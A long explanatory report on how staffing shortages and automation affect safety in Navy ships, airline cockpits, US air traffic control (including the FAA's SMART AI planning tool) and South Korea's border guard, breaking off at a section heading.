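The investigators did not attribute the accident to the size of the destroyer's crew in any of their 27 findings. They did consider staffing on the tanker's bridge, which had fewer people than the owner's rules required, and concluded that more people would probably not have helped. The NTSB counted 315 people aboard the Fitzgerald and 280 aboard the McCain. These totals include officers, so they are not directly comparable with the 2009 average of 240 enlisted sailors per destroyer, but the Fitzgerald, at least, almost certainly had a larger crew than it would have had at the low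 point of optimal manning.

GAO went further than the NTSB in *Navy Readiness* (2024), which maintains that the Navy had historically given ships fewer people than safe operation required, and that these shortfalls contributed to both collisions. They probably did so by causing overwork and poor training. GAO had noted in 2021 that the Navy counted overwork, fatigue and poor training among the causes, and a larger crew can spread the work and spare experienced sailors to teach. A larger crew would not have been enough on the McCain, however. The console allowed one person to both steer and control the engines, and the accident began when the captain tried to give one of those jobs back to a second person. More sailors might have let the lee helmsman sleep, but they would not have known how to transfer control of the engines without also transferring the steering if nobody had taught them.

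The collisions are therefore weak evidence that cutting crews in 2001 caused sailors' deaths in 2017. They are stronger evidence of poor oversight, because the Navy installed controls that needed careful training and then sent the ships to sea without checking that their crews were rested and knew how to use them.

### What the Navy reversed

According to a 2017 GAO audit, the Navy concluded in 2010 that optimal manning had harmed readiness, and began restoring crews. That was nine years after the pilot projects and six years after it extended the cuts across its cruisers and destroyers. GAO added that crews on newer types of ship had also grown as the Navy gained experience operating them.

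The Navy also decided to replace the touch-screen throttles with mechanical ones. This was still a plan two years after the McCain collision, when Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* covered the NTSB's findings. The McCain returned to operations in June 2020, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, which puts the damage at more than $223 million.

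New rules on rest have had less effect than the Navy intended. It required watch schedules that protect sleep, but a GAO survey described by The Washington Times (2021) found that more than 60% of officers slept five hours or less on deployment. When the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman hit a merchant ship near Egypt in February 2025, the rules entitled its watch teams to seven and a half hours of sleep a day. Sailors standing watch on deck reported getting two to four hours, according to Military Times' *Navy report on Truman crash cites fatigue, poor seamanship as factors*.

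### Crews in 2026 and the case for uncrewed vessels

The Navy's ships are still not fully crewed. In late 2023, its carriers, surface ships and attack submarines lacked nearly 14,000 of the enlisted sailors they needed, according to GAO figures in Defense News' *How a sailor shortage is crippling ship maintenance at sea*. *Military Readiness* (Maurer, 2026), GAO's testimony to the Senate in March, repeated that the Navy does not fill all required positions. In a GAO survey cited in the testimony, 63% of ships' second-in-command officers reported at least moderate difficulty completing repairs at sea with the sailors they had.

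The Navy reports that its staffing is improving. Caudle, the service's top admiral, testified in May that it had 4,634 additional sailors at sea and 88.2% of posts filled (*On the Posture of the United States Navy*, 2026). The blog Navy Matters (2026) gives the same percentage for the previous December 3, along with 20,683 empty posts, so Caudle's figure may have been several months old. In April, Czerewko projected that shortfalls would shrink by 30% by the end of the fiscal year (*Military Department Personnel Chiefs*, 2026).

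Filled posts can also hide a lack of experience. GAO's 2024 audit found that the Navy counts some junior sailors as filling senior positions, and by May 2026 the Navy had not shown that it had stopped. The Navy also rejected GAO's recommendation to make clear that only the Navy Manpower Analysis Center can validate how many sailors a ship requires. The center had received instructions in 2002 to make its model require fewer sailors.

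The Navy now says little about recruiting trouble when it argues for uncrewed vessels. Caudle presents a mix of crewed and uncrewed ships as a way to gain "combat mass" and flexibility, and warns that without it the Navy may lack the capacity to win a major war. The same testimony describes recruiting as a success. The Navy signed up 44,096 people in fiscal 2025 against a goal of 40,600, and the U.S. Navy (2026) announced in July that it had already met its 2026 goal of 45,000. Czerewko reported that the Navy now has more new recruits than it can train. If the Navy wanted uncrewed ships mainly because it could not find sailors, these officials would have had little reason to hide it from the committees that fund both ships and sailors. More likely, the Navy wants a larger fleet than it can afford to build and crew in the usual way.

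## Airline cockpits: a regulator that did not lower the bar

Airlines began removing the third crew member from large jets about twenty years before the US Navy removed lookouts from its destroyers, and they had better evidence for doing so. Jets such as the Boeing 727 carried two pilots and a *flight engineer*, who watched the gauges for fuel, engines, electrical power and cabin pressure and adjusted those systems by hand. By the late 1970s, manufacturers could automate most of this work with computers that monitored the systems and displayed faults on a screen.

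The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, argued that the engineer also looked out for other aircraft and caught the pilots' mistakes. In 1980, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approved a new version of the DC-9 for a crew of two, and Boeing was preparing larger two-person aircraft. ALPA threatened a nationwide stoppage. President Reagan appointed a task force on crew size in March 1981, and the union agreed to abide by its findings.

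The task force held hearings, visited manufacturers and studied accident records. Airlines had flown smaller jets with two pilots since the 1960s, alongside the three-person 727, so the task force could compare the two kinds of crew in service. It found no sign that the third person had made flights safer, and concluded in July 1981 that two pilots could safely fly the new aircraft. Boeing then converted 767s that it had started building with a flight engineer's station.

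Two-pilot aircraft gradually took over almost all airline flying, while the rate of fatal accidents fell steeply. The fall is good evidence that smaller crews were not much more dangerous, but it does not show that they were safer, because better engines, ground-proximity warnings and crew training arrived in the same decades. Airlines wanted the change mainly to save a salary. They handed over fairly little discretionary judgment, since most of the flight engineer's work was comparing readings with known limits, and the two remaining pilots could still check each other's decisions.

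### Proposals for one pilot at the controls

Two newer proposals would remove that check. In *extended minimum crew operations*, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, and both are at the controls for takeoff and landing. In *single-pilot operations*, there is only one pilot on board. According to the news site Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 for approval of the first arrangement.

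The longest flights now carry three or four pilots, so that two can always be at the controls while the others rest. Extended minimum crew operations (eMCOs) aim to reduce that number, according to *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025). Airbus presented the idea as a benefit to crews, who could "better organise their presence in the cockpit during the cruise phase".

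EASA gave several reasons for studying the proposals: advances in technology, possible gains in safety and efficiency, and the needs of the industry. It did not list a pilot shortage as a reason. Needing fewer pilots per flight would help an airline that could not recruit enough of them, but it would also help a fully staffed airline.

Even the savings are uncertain. Zon and Roelen examined an airline's costs item by item and found that most would not change, while the airline would have to pay for new systems, procedures and training. They assumed that EU limits on flight time would not change. Under those limits, two pilots cannot work the longest flights, even if one of them sleeps well on board. Airlines could carry fewer pilots only if regulators also allowed a crew of two to stay on duty longer. The manufacturers' financial case therefore seems to depend on relaxing a second safety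 rule.

### Are pilots scarce?

Boeing forecast in 2025 that the world will need 660,000 new airline pilots over the next twenty years. This figure covers both growth and the replacement of pilots who retire, so there will be a shortage only if too few people train. There was more direct evidence of a shortage in 2022, when American regional airlines parked aircraft and dropped routes to small cities because larger airlines had hired away their pilots.

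ALPA replied that the country was producing more than enough qualified pilots and that the regional airlines paid too little to keep them. Several of those airlines then raised starting pay sharply, and by 2024 some large airlines had slowed or paused hiring. Both sides were partly right. Some airlines could not hire enough pilots at the pay they offered, and new pilots take years to train, but the shortage eased faster than one caused by demographics could have.

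Most new American airline pilots need 1,500 hours of flying experience. In 2022, Republic Airways, a regional carrier, asked the FAA to accept 750 hours from graduates of its own training program. The FAA refused, and said it was overly simplistic to argue that an exemption would relieve a pilot shortage.

### How the equivalence test works

EASA commissioned a consortium led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research center, to examine the two proposals. The consortium mainly examined whether having one pilot in the cruise could be as safe as having two. It reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments, and it completed its final reports in June 2025.

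The researchers listed situations that a crew may face, such as a fuel leak, a storm on the route or a sick passenger. For each one, they worked out what the second pilot contributes, what could replace that contribution, and whether the replacement would work as well. If a pilot collapses, for example, the other notices and takes over. In a 1971 simulation, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice a subtle incapacitation, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. Zon and Roelen therefore require any monitoring device to perform about that well.

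EU rules currently require two pilots on airliners, and the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes to change that. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck explain in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (2025) that if the EU lifted this requirement, a manufacturer would still have to demonstrate that one person could manage every task in every phase of flight, including navigation, communication and command decisions. Airbus told the industry in 2022 that its design would detect drowsiness, reduce workload and even allow a safe lavatory break, but the manufacturers did not give the researchers details of how this would work. Zon and Roelen repeatedly note that, without those details, they could not estimate how effective a system would be.

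The baseline is a crew of two pilots who fly together throughout, apart from short breaks and *controlled rest*, a nap of up to 45 minutes that current rules permit. A pilot shortage does not change this baseline, because an airline that cannot find a second pilot has to cancel the flight. There are therefore no understaffed flights that a manufacturer could promise to improve on. Passengers on a cancelled flight lose a trip but are safe on the ground, whereas the patients on the invented ward are already in their beds when a nurse fails to arrive.

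The number of people on board is another reason to keep the standard high. Regulators accept single-pilot flights in small aircraft partly because a crash would kill fewer people. A large airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers.

A manufacturer could object that this comparison flatters present crews, since real pilots get tired. In the consortium's survey, 4,161 pilots reported on incapacitation or impairment, and on average they had noticed a subtle case in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. Many described falling asleep or seeing a colleague do so. The survey did not define "subtle", and pilots worried about the proposals may have been more likely to answer it. If the figure is even roughly right, planned sleep might be better than accidental sleep. However, the figure counts cases that another pilot noticed, and a lone pilot would not have that safeguard.

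### The hazards of flying alone

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite American figures for 1980 to 1989 that show how much a second pilot matters when the first is incapacitated. Pilots on scheduled airlines became incapacitated 51 times, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft. Small aircraft on charter and other on-demand flights had 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. Extended minimum crew operations would keep a second pilot on board, but that pilot might be asleep when the first one collapsed.

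Cameras can measure how often a pilot blinks, but Zon and Roelen doubt that they work reliably in all lighting or when the pilot wears sunglasses. Pilots would probably reject sensors attached to the body. Software could check for illogical commands, but a pilot may not need to enter any commands for long stretches of the cruise. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that might be too late, and many cargo flights have no flight attendants.

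*Sleep inertia*, the grogginess that follows sleep, can impair a resting pilot's thinking for up to 35 minutes after waking. But if the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically stays fully capable for only 15 to 30 seconds. The pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask within that time, and the researchers could not say whether this was feasible.

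Cross-checking is even harder to replace, because it covers judgment as well as routine actions. Software might catch a wrong altitude setting, but Zon and Roelen found no technical or procedural substitute for a colleague who questions a decision. A pilot who checks his own decision may well repeat the misunderstanding that led to it.

The study also considered toilet breaks. The planned periods alone lasted up to 150 minutes, while healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours on average. A pilot who could not wait would leave the controls to someone who had just woken up.

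### The simulator experiments

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich, with each crew flying two scenarios for a total of 18 runs. The captain left the cockpit to "rest" while the other pilot flew alone. After being called back, the captain was supposed to observe for 15 minutes without touching anything or joining in decisions, to simulate recovery from sleep.

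In one scenario, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then got worse, while bad weather closed Lisbon airport, the obvious place to land. In the other, one hydraulic system overheated over the Atlantic, and a second failed just as the captain returned to his seat.

The lone pilots carried out the emergency checklists correctly but had more trouble with decisions. In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot chose an airport and diverted without waiting for the captain to return and recover. Crews later corrected four of those eight choices. One pilot had headed for Lisbon without noticing that it was closed, and found the mistake only when he explained his reasoning to the captain. Another pilot waited, and kept flying toward Iceland with two failed hydraulic systems, getting farther from the airports in Britain. Under this procedure, the lone pilot had to either decide without a check or lose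 time.

The captains broke the 15-minute rule in 11 of the 18 runs, often by helping with landing calculations. Several pilots called the rule artificial, and the captain is responsible for the aircraft. This suggests that crews would often ignore such a safeguard in a real emergency. Because the captains helped, the workload ratings probably understate the strain of working alone. On a scale of 0 to 10, the lone pilots' median rating for mental demand was 3 with the sick passenger and 7.9 with the hydraulic failures. Two of them gave the maximum of 10, although the autopilot worked throughout.

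The captains in Munich had not slept, but Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*, let the resting pilot sleep in his seat in an Airbus A320 simulator. The crews arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep. Two crews completed two and a half hours with only one pilot on duty. For the other three, the researchers interrupted this period after 67 minutes with news that the destination airport had closed, and simulated an engine fire three minutes later.

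Waking up did not clearly slow the crews' urgent actions. The interrupted crews took an average of 1.0 minutes to press the fire button, compared with 0.9 minutes for the crews whose sleeper had been awake for an hour. However, one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs.

The pilots who stayed on duty may have been a greater risk than the colleagues they woke. Four of the five reported high fatigue while alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. One suggested that after hours alone he might be a bigger problem in an emergency than the colleague he had just woken. Hamann et al. (2026), reviewing research on mental fatigue, similarly warn that long, uneventful monitoring can make a lone pilot lose track of what a highly automated aircraft is doing. More automation could therefore reduce a pilot's workload but leave him less ready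 to take over.

Neither experiment was large enough to estimate how often anything would go wrong. In ten months, Fischer and colleagues recruited only five of the ten crews they wanted; participation was unpaid and the subject had become politically sensitive. They also had no comparison crew flying the same route with both pilots awake, so some of the fatigue may have come from the early start. Still, a regulator that demands proof of equivalence can refuse an arrangement without knowing exactly how dangerous it is.

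### The decision and the position in 2026

EASA concluded that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with present cockpit designs and within the limits of the research. This is weaker than a finding that the proposal is unsafe. If the regulator had been required to prove danger, the manufacturers might have been free to go ahead on the same evidence.

EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that monitors the crew's alertness and reduces their workload, and to prove its benefits first on ordinary flights with two pilots. If a drowsiness detector misses something during such a trial, the other pilot could still notice. The 1981 task force could draw on years of flights with two-person crews, but no airline has comparable experience flying large jets with one pilot at the controls. EASA's approach would test the equipment without exposing passengers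 to that arrangement, although it could not show how pilots behave after two hours alone.

In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews by three years (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Airbus and Dassault had hoped reduced-crew flights would begin as early as 2027. Andrea Boiardi, an EASA manager quoted by AviTrader, had considered the most advanced aircraft, such as the A350, suitable for a single pilot during cruise because they exceed the minimum safety standards. After the study, even Airbus must prove its new systems with two pilots before EASA will consider fewer.

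AI is entering the cockpit as an aid to full crews. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA was moving toward separate AI requirements for different areas of aviation. Unions want to keep the two-pilot rule whatever the equipment can do, and the ITF, an international federation of transport unions, has joined a campaign called Safety Starts with 2. Pilots' unions have jobs to protect as well as passengers, but the simulator results support their central argument about cross-checking.

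The FAA is bringing AI into air traffic planning, but it has recently become stricter about pilots flying alone. For 40 years it let some owners of Cessna Citation 500-series business jets fly with one pilot, although the aircraft's certification called for two. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the agency withdrew the exemption in September 2026, affecting about 1,250 aircraft. The German report *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) attributes the decision to fatal accidents and widespread violations of the exemption's conditions. Owners must now find a second pilot or ground the aircraft.

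## Air traffic control in the United States: fewer controllers required, and an AI planning tool

EASA could demand proof from Airbus because EASA neither sold aircraft nor staffed flights. In American air traffic control, by contrast, the FAA sets the safety rules, employs most of the controllers and chooses their software. When it is short of controllers, it also decides how many it needs and how thoroughly to test a new tool.

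A controller's main job is *separation*, keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. Tower controllers do this on and near the runways, approach controllers in the airspace around large airports, and controllers at 22 *en route centers* at higher altitudes. *Flow management* means planning, often hours ahead, how many flights to send through each part of the sky, so that no controller has to separate more aircraft than he or she can handle. A separation error can kill people within a minute, whereas a flow error usually causes delays, though it can also overload a controller.

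### The 1981 strike and the first plan to automate

On August 3, 1981, about 13,000 controllers went on strike over pay, hours and working conditions, although federal law forbade it. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed the more than 11,000 who stayed out, about two-thirds of the workforce. Supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had not joined the strike kept the system running. The FAA coped with the shortage mainly by reducing traffic. It told airlines to cancel about half of their peak-hour flights at 22 major airports, and held other flights on the ground until there was room for them in the air.

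Within months, the FAA also had a plan to automate much of the controllers' work. In its most ambitious stage, computers would predict conflicts between aircraft, choose a solution and eventually send instructions to the cockpit, while people supervised. The FAA expected each controller to handle more traffic, and so to need fewer of them. In 1988 it hired IBM to build the new consoles and software, which were supposed to be out of service for no more than a few seconds a year. The FAA kept changing its requirements, and the software proved much harder to write than either side had expected. The estimated cost rose from about $2.5 billion to about $7 billion. The FAA broke up the program in 1994, long before computers could take over the job of keeping aircraft apart.

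The shortage had made automation attractive, but the software did not work, and the FAA rebuilt its workforce by hiring. Many of the replacements were about the same age, so they later retired at about the same time.

### The shortage in 2026

In May 2026, the FAA published *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, which covers the years to 2028. The agency had about 11,000 certified controllers in April and 4,000 people in training. About 1,000 of those trainees had already certified at one facility and were learning the airspace of another. A new controller needs two to three years at a facility to certify.

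Overtime fills much of the gap. Between fiscal 2013 and fiscal 2025, its cost rose from $53 million to $259 million and its share of working time from 1.7% to 7.3%. The FAA considers the levels since 2023 far beyond any reasonable use of mandatory overtime, and warns that chronic overtime causes fatigue and burnout and drives controllers to leave.

The controller shortage stems mostly from budget and training problems. After automatic federal spending cuts, hiring fell 1,362 people short of plan between 2013 and 2015. The 2019 government shutdown and the pandemic disrupted hiring again. The FAA calls training capacity the main limit on growth. It expects to lose 743 students at its academy in 2026, about a third of the number of people it plans to hire that year. Controllers must also usually retire at 56.

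Better pay has helped the FAA recruit and keep controllers. In 2025, it raised starting pay for academy students by nearly 30% and hired 2,028 trainees, the most since 2008. Almost 400 controllers and supervisors who could have retired stayed in return for bonuses totaling about $12.3 million, or about $31,000 each. Their replacements would take years to train.

The shortage is also uneven. In September 2025, the facility that handles approaches to New York's airports had 112 certified controllers against a new target of 160, while the tower at Akron-Canton in Ohio had 19 against a target of 15. Moving people from Ohio to New York is slow because even experienced controllers have to retrain, and many do not want to go.

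### A lower staffing target

The 2026 plan lowered the FAA's target for certified controllers from 14,633 to 12,563, a cut of 14%. The FAA attributes the new figure to a revised *availability factor*, which it reduced from 2.14 to 1.87. This factor is the number of controllers the FAA must employ for each one it needs at work. It is greater than one because facilities operate every day of the year, while controllers have days off, take leave, fall ill and attend training.

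If one controller has to be at work every day, a factor of 2.14 means each employee covers about 171 days a year (365 divided by 2.14), and a factor of 1.87 means about 195 days. The FAA now assumes that each controller can work about 24 more operational shifts a year, or nearly five working weeks.

Dividing each target by its factor gives a rough estimate of how many controllers the FAA wants at work on an average day.

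| | Previous target | 2026 target |
|---|---|---|
| Certified controllers required | 14,633 | 12,563 |
| Availability factor | 2.14 | 1.87 |
| Target divided by factor | about 6,840 | about 6,720 |
| Share filled by 11,000 controllers | 75% | 88% |

The number of controllers needed at work fell by less than 2%. If the FAA had kept the earlier figure of 6,840 and changed only the factor, its target would have dropped to about 12,790, so the factor would account for roughly 90% of the cut.

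This calculation assumes that both targets come from comparable models, which is uncertain. The FAA has used its own staffing standards for more than 30 years. In 2015, its operations branch and the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), developed a second model together. In 2024, Congress told the FAA to use the joint model until the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had reviewed both. The FAA confirms that its previous plan used the factor of 2.14, but it describes the 2026 method as a new model. The two models may count the work differently, and the similar results may be partly a coincidence. Still, the FAA attributes the lower target to the new factor, so the factor was probably the main cause.

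The FAA lowered the number of controllers it requires, which cut the shortage from about 3,600 to about 1,600, measured against 11,000 certified controllers, without anyone being hired. The US Navy had reduced its shortage of sailors in much the same way. Unlike the Navy, the FAA acted after an outside review. It is also still hiring as fast as it can train people, with goals of 2,200, 2,300 and 2,400 recruits over three years.

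### The argument over the target

A National Academies panel published that review, *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative*, in June 2025. The panel concluded that the FAA's older staffing standards were sound, recommended improvements, and found that some facilities had too many controllers and others too few. The FAA (2026) said when it announced the plan that it had based the new target on the panel's findings. But a sound method can still produce a poor estimate if the availability factor is wrong.

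The new factor is plausible. A full-time employee has about 260 working days a year. A long-serving federal employee can take 26 days of annual leave, 13 of sick leave and 11 public holidays, which leaves 210. The new factor leaves about 15 of those days for training and other duties, down from almost 40 under the old one. Fifteen days may be enough for an experienced controller in a quiet tower, but it is probably too few for one who spends much of the year teaching trainees, if the FAA counts teaching days as time away from operational work. The FAA is now hiring more trainees than it has in years.

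The FAA also argues that its controllers could do more during each shift. They spent an average of 4.7 hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic in 2008 and 4.0 hours in 2025. According to the FAA, they spent another 1.2 hours on other duties and were available for 2.3 hours, not counting an hour for lunch and breaks. Managers still write the rosters by hand. If scheduling software raised the time spent directing traffic from four hours to five, 11,000 controllers could do as much as 13,750 do now, more than enough to meet the target.

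Some of the 2.3 hours must be wasted, but not all, and the average alone doesn't show how much. A tower needs enough people for its busiest hour, and some of them will have little to do in the next. Even a tower with almost no traffic needs someone present. A controller who has just handled an intense hour may also need longer to recover than the official break allows.

NATCA favored the joint model and its higher target. It has long argued that only certified controllers should count toward a target, but the FAA is adopting a measure, recommended by the National Academies panel, that counts each trainee as a fraction of a controller. Many trainees can already work some positions alone, but the FAA acknowledges that regularly relying on them delays their certification. A facility could therefore look better staffed this year but have fewer certified controllers next year.

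Whether the plan eliminates the shortage depends on how much trainees count. The FAA announced that the plan would "erase the longstanding staffing shortage", but it forecasts 11,312 certified controllers at the end of fiscal 2028, 1,251 below the new target. It also expects almost 4,500 trainees at its facilities by then. If each counted as slightly more than a quarter of a certified controller, the total would meet the target.

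NATCA has an interest in a high target, because more controllers mean more members and less overtime for each, while the FAA has an interest in a target it can reach. Overtime will be a fairer test than either side's model. If controllers are available for 195 days a year, facilities that meet the new target should need little overtime. If those facilities still depend on six-day weeks, the factor is too low.

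### Staffing and the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. One controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, although two controllers could have split the work.

The NTSB investigated and listed the FAA's decisions about the airspace first among the causes. The FAA had put a helicopter route very close to the path of aircraft landing on one of the runways, had not acted on evidence of the danger, and had relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. The board also listed the tower team's heavy workload from combining the two positions as a cause, and the volume of arrivals, which regularly strained the tower's staff, as a contributing factor.

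The collision shows how staffing can affect safety even when a tower has enough employees. Enough controllers were on shift that evening to separate the positions, so the accident is not proof that the national shortage caused the deaths. A national target determines how many people the FAA tries to employ, but a supervisor has to decide when traffic is too heavy for one person. Years of shortage may make combined positions seem normal, though that is harder to prove than the workload of a single evening.

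### How SMART works

The same airspace was the first test area for the FAA's new AI planning tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). The startup Air Space Intelligence developed SMART under a 12-year, $875 million contract awarded in June 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volume and the number of controllers at work. It predicts where there will be more flights than controllers can handle and identifies other routes. People carry out the remaining steps, according to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026). Specialists at a center in Washington review the results and send scheduling recommendations to the FAA's national command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center passes them to the facilities that control the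 affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them.

The tool might, for example, improve how flights are routed around thunderstorms. The FAA now closes stormy airspace in large rectangular blocks, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely use. ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) reports that SMART is supposed to show planners these gaps more clearly. A planner who could see that a gap would stay open for the next hour might send flights through it instead of on a long detour.

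The FAA started using SMART on September 21, 2026, for flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. On November 10, it announced that it was extending the tool to the airspace of all 22 en route centers. By then, according to the FAA, planners had used SMART to find new routes for 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and almost 80 gallons of fuel per flight.

The 180 flights over 50 days average fewer than four a day. The figures do not show how many of those flights the planners would have rerouted without SMART, or whether any of the new routes made work harder for controllers elsewhere. They are evidence that the tool can save fuel and time. Proving that it is safe would require different measurements, such as how often its forecasts were wrong and how often a recommendation sent too much traffic to one controller.

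### The questions from Congress

On October 9, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART. They wrote in their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports. Several sources had told them that front-line safety workers learned of the launch only days in advance, or not at all. They also warned that overworked people are particularly likely to rely too much on automated recommendations.

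The lawmakers asked about standards that SMART should arguably have met. They wanted to know whether the FAA had completed its usual safety-risk document, formally approved the tool for service, or skipped any steps to meet the launch date. They also cited a White House budget office memorandum that treats AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact. Such systems require testing before use, an impact assessment with independent review, and adequate operator training. The FAA could argue that a planning tool does not control traffic, but the lawmakers asked it to put any such decision in writing.

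Four days later, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office to review the tool. They feared it might "hallucinate safety-critical information" (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*). Language models are known to hallucinate, but a forecasting system can also be wrong for simpler reasons, such as bad weather data. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI".

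The letter to the auditors, which ABC News quotes, complained that front-line staff "apparently had little to no input" into SMART's development and had received limited training. The complaint does not show that the FAA deliberately excluded NATCA. The October 9 letter asked whether the FAA had consulted the union and met any duty to bargain with it, so its signers evidently did not know. If the complaint is accurate, though, the FAA passed up an easy source of criticism, since controllers would be among the first to notice an impractical route.

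The extension in November is more troubling than the missing documents, which may exist without being public. The lawmakers had understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before using it more widely, but the agency announced the national extension on the 50th day. Pope and Ryan both noted that the announcement did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. An agency can reasonably end a trial early if the results are clear, but it should then be able to publish the results and the standard it used to judge them.

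Twenty-four House Democrats wrote on November 24 that they had still received no "substantive information" proving that the FAA had properly validated the system. They asked what would keep air traffic control working if SMART failed, and whether the FAA had retaliated against employees who objected to the pace of the rollout (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). The retaliation remains an allegation. The FAA declined to comment and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly (The Jerusalem Post, *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*).

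The House critics belong to the party opposed to the administration, which is a reason to check their claims but not to dismiss their questions. In early October, before the national extension, one of them, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, said that a conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, had eased some of his worries, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*.

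### The ground stop of November 13

Three days after the FAA announced the extension, it stopped most flights across the country for more than four hours. Radar and communications had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 en route centers. The evidence points to a failure in the telecommunications network, although the timing led some people to suspect that SMART was the cause.

Technicians tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on October 21. On November 13, one of them forced the installation through even though a flaw in a fiber-optic line was preventing the router from configuring properly, Bedford told Congress, according to the Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). The router then flooded the network with messages, overwhelming the FAA's older equipment. The FAA counted roughly 1,000 connection attempts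 every four to five seconds.

The companies involved disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper wire to fiber. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the router's manufacturer says the device worked as the installer had configured it. None of these accounts involves SMART. Ryan reports that the FAA has ruled out the tool as a cause, noting that it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

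The ground stop is therefore not evidence against SMART, but it makes the lawmakers' question about outages more pressing, because the FAA's network carried a local error to most of the country within hours. If SMART failed, controllers could still separate aircraft, but planners might have to return quickly to older methods. Their ability to do so would depend on whether they had kept practicing those methods.

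### What the FAA handed over

SMART is on the filtering and recommending rungs of the ladder of handover. It directs planners' attention to certain problems and suggests routes, and people at three successive offices can reject a suggestion. The FAA emphasizes in its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated. The 1980s plan would have given computers a much larger role.

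Three human checks may still be weaker than they look. A local manager who receives a recommendation forwarded by two other offices may assume that they examined it carefully, while the specialists in Washington may expect the local manager to catch any mistake. The refusal rate would help show whether these checks work, but a rate near zero could mean either that the recommendations are excellent or that managers have stopped judging them. Only a review of individual cases could show which. The October 9 letter asked whether the FAA records refusals.

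A poor recommendation is also less dangerous than a poor separation instruction, because a controller who receives too many aircraft can ask for fewer, and the FAA can hold flights on the ground. It would therefore be reasonable to require less proof than EASA does for reduced cockpit crews. But there should still be a public standard, especially since a bad plan is most likely to cause harm at a facility that is already short-staffed.

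The evidence that the shortage led the FAA to adopt SMART is mixed. The FAA promotes the tool as a way to cut delays, save fuel and make room for more flights, which a fully staffed agency would also want. But in its workforce plan, the FAA presents the same kind of planning as a way to reduce controllers' workload, stress and fatigue. SMART also uses data on controller staffing, so planners can send fewer flights toward a facility with too few people on shift. That could make a short-staffed day safer than if traffic arrived as scheduled. It could also make the shortage less visible to passengers, who would notice a slightly longer route less than a cancelled flight.

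## South Korea's border guard: sensors in place of conscripts

The FAA can end its shortage of controllers by training more of them, but South Korea's army is short of soldiers because the country has fewer young men to conscript. Its active-duty forces shrank from about 560,000 people in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Nearly all able-bodied men must serve, for 18 months in the army, so the number of soldiers depends heavily on the number of boys born two decades earlier.

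The number of 20-year-old men in South Korea fell by 30% between 2019 and 2025, to 230,000. According to a defense ministry report described in The Sun Malaysia's *South Korea's military has shrunk by 20% in six years*, the military had 50,000 fewer people than the country's defense requires. The Korea Times' *S. Korea's low birth rate poses challenges to military conscription* cites an official estimate that the number of 20-year-old men will fall to 143,000 in 2040.

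The birth rate is the main cause of the shortage, but governments have added to it by shortening military service, which lasted 36 months in 1953. President Lee Jae Myung has proposed a 10-month term for ordinary conscripts, along with more professional soldiers in technical jobs, as Yi (2026) explains in *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military*. If 200,000 men enlist every year, an 18-month term keeps 300,000 in uniform at any time, while a 10-month term keeps about 167,000.

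### From 22,000 guards to 6,000

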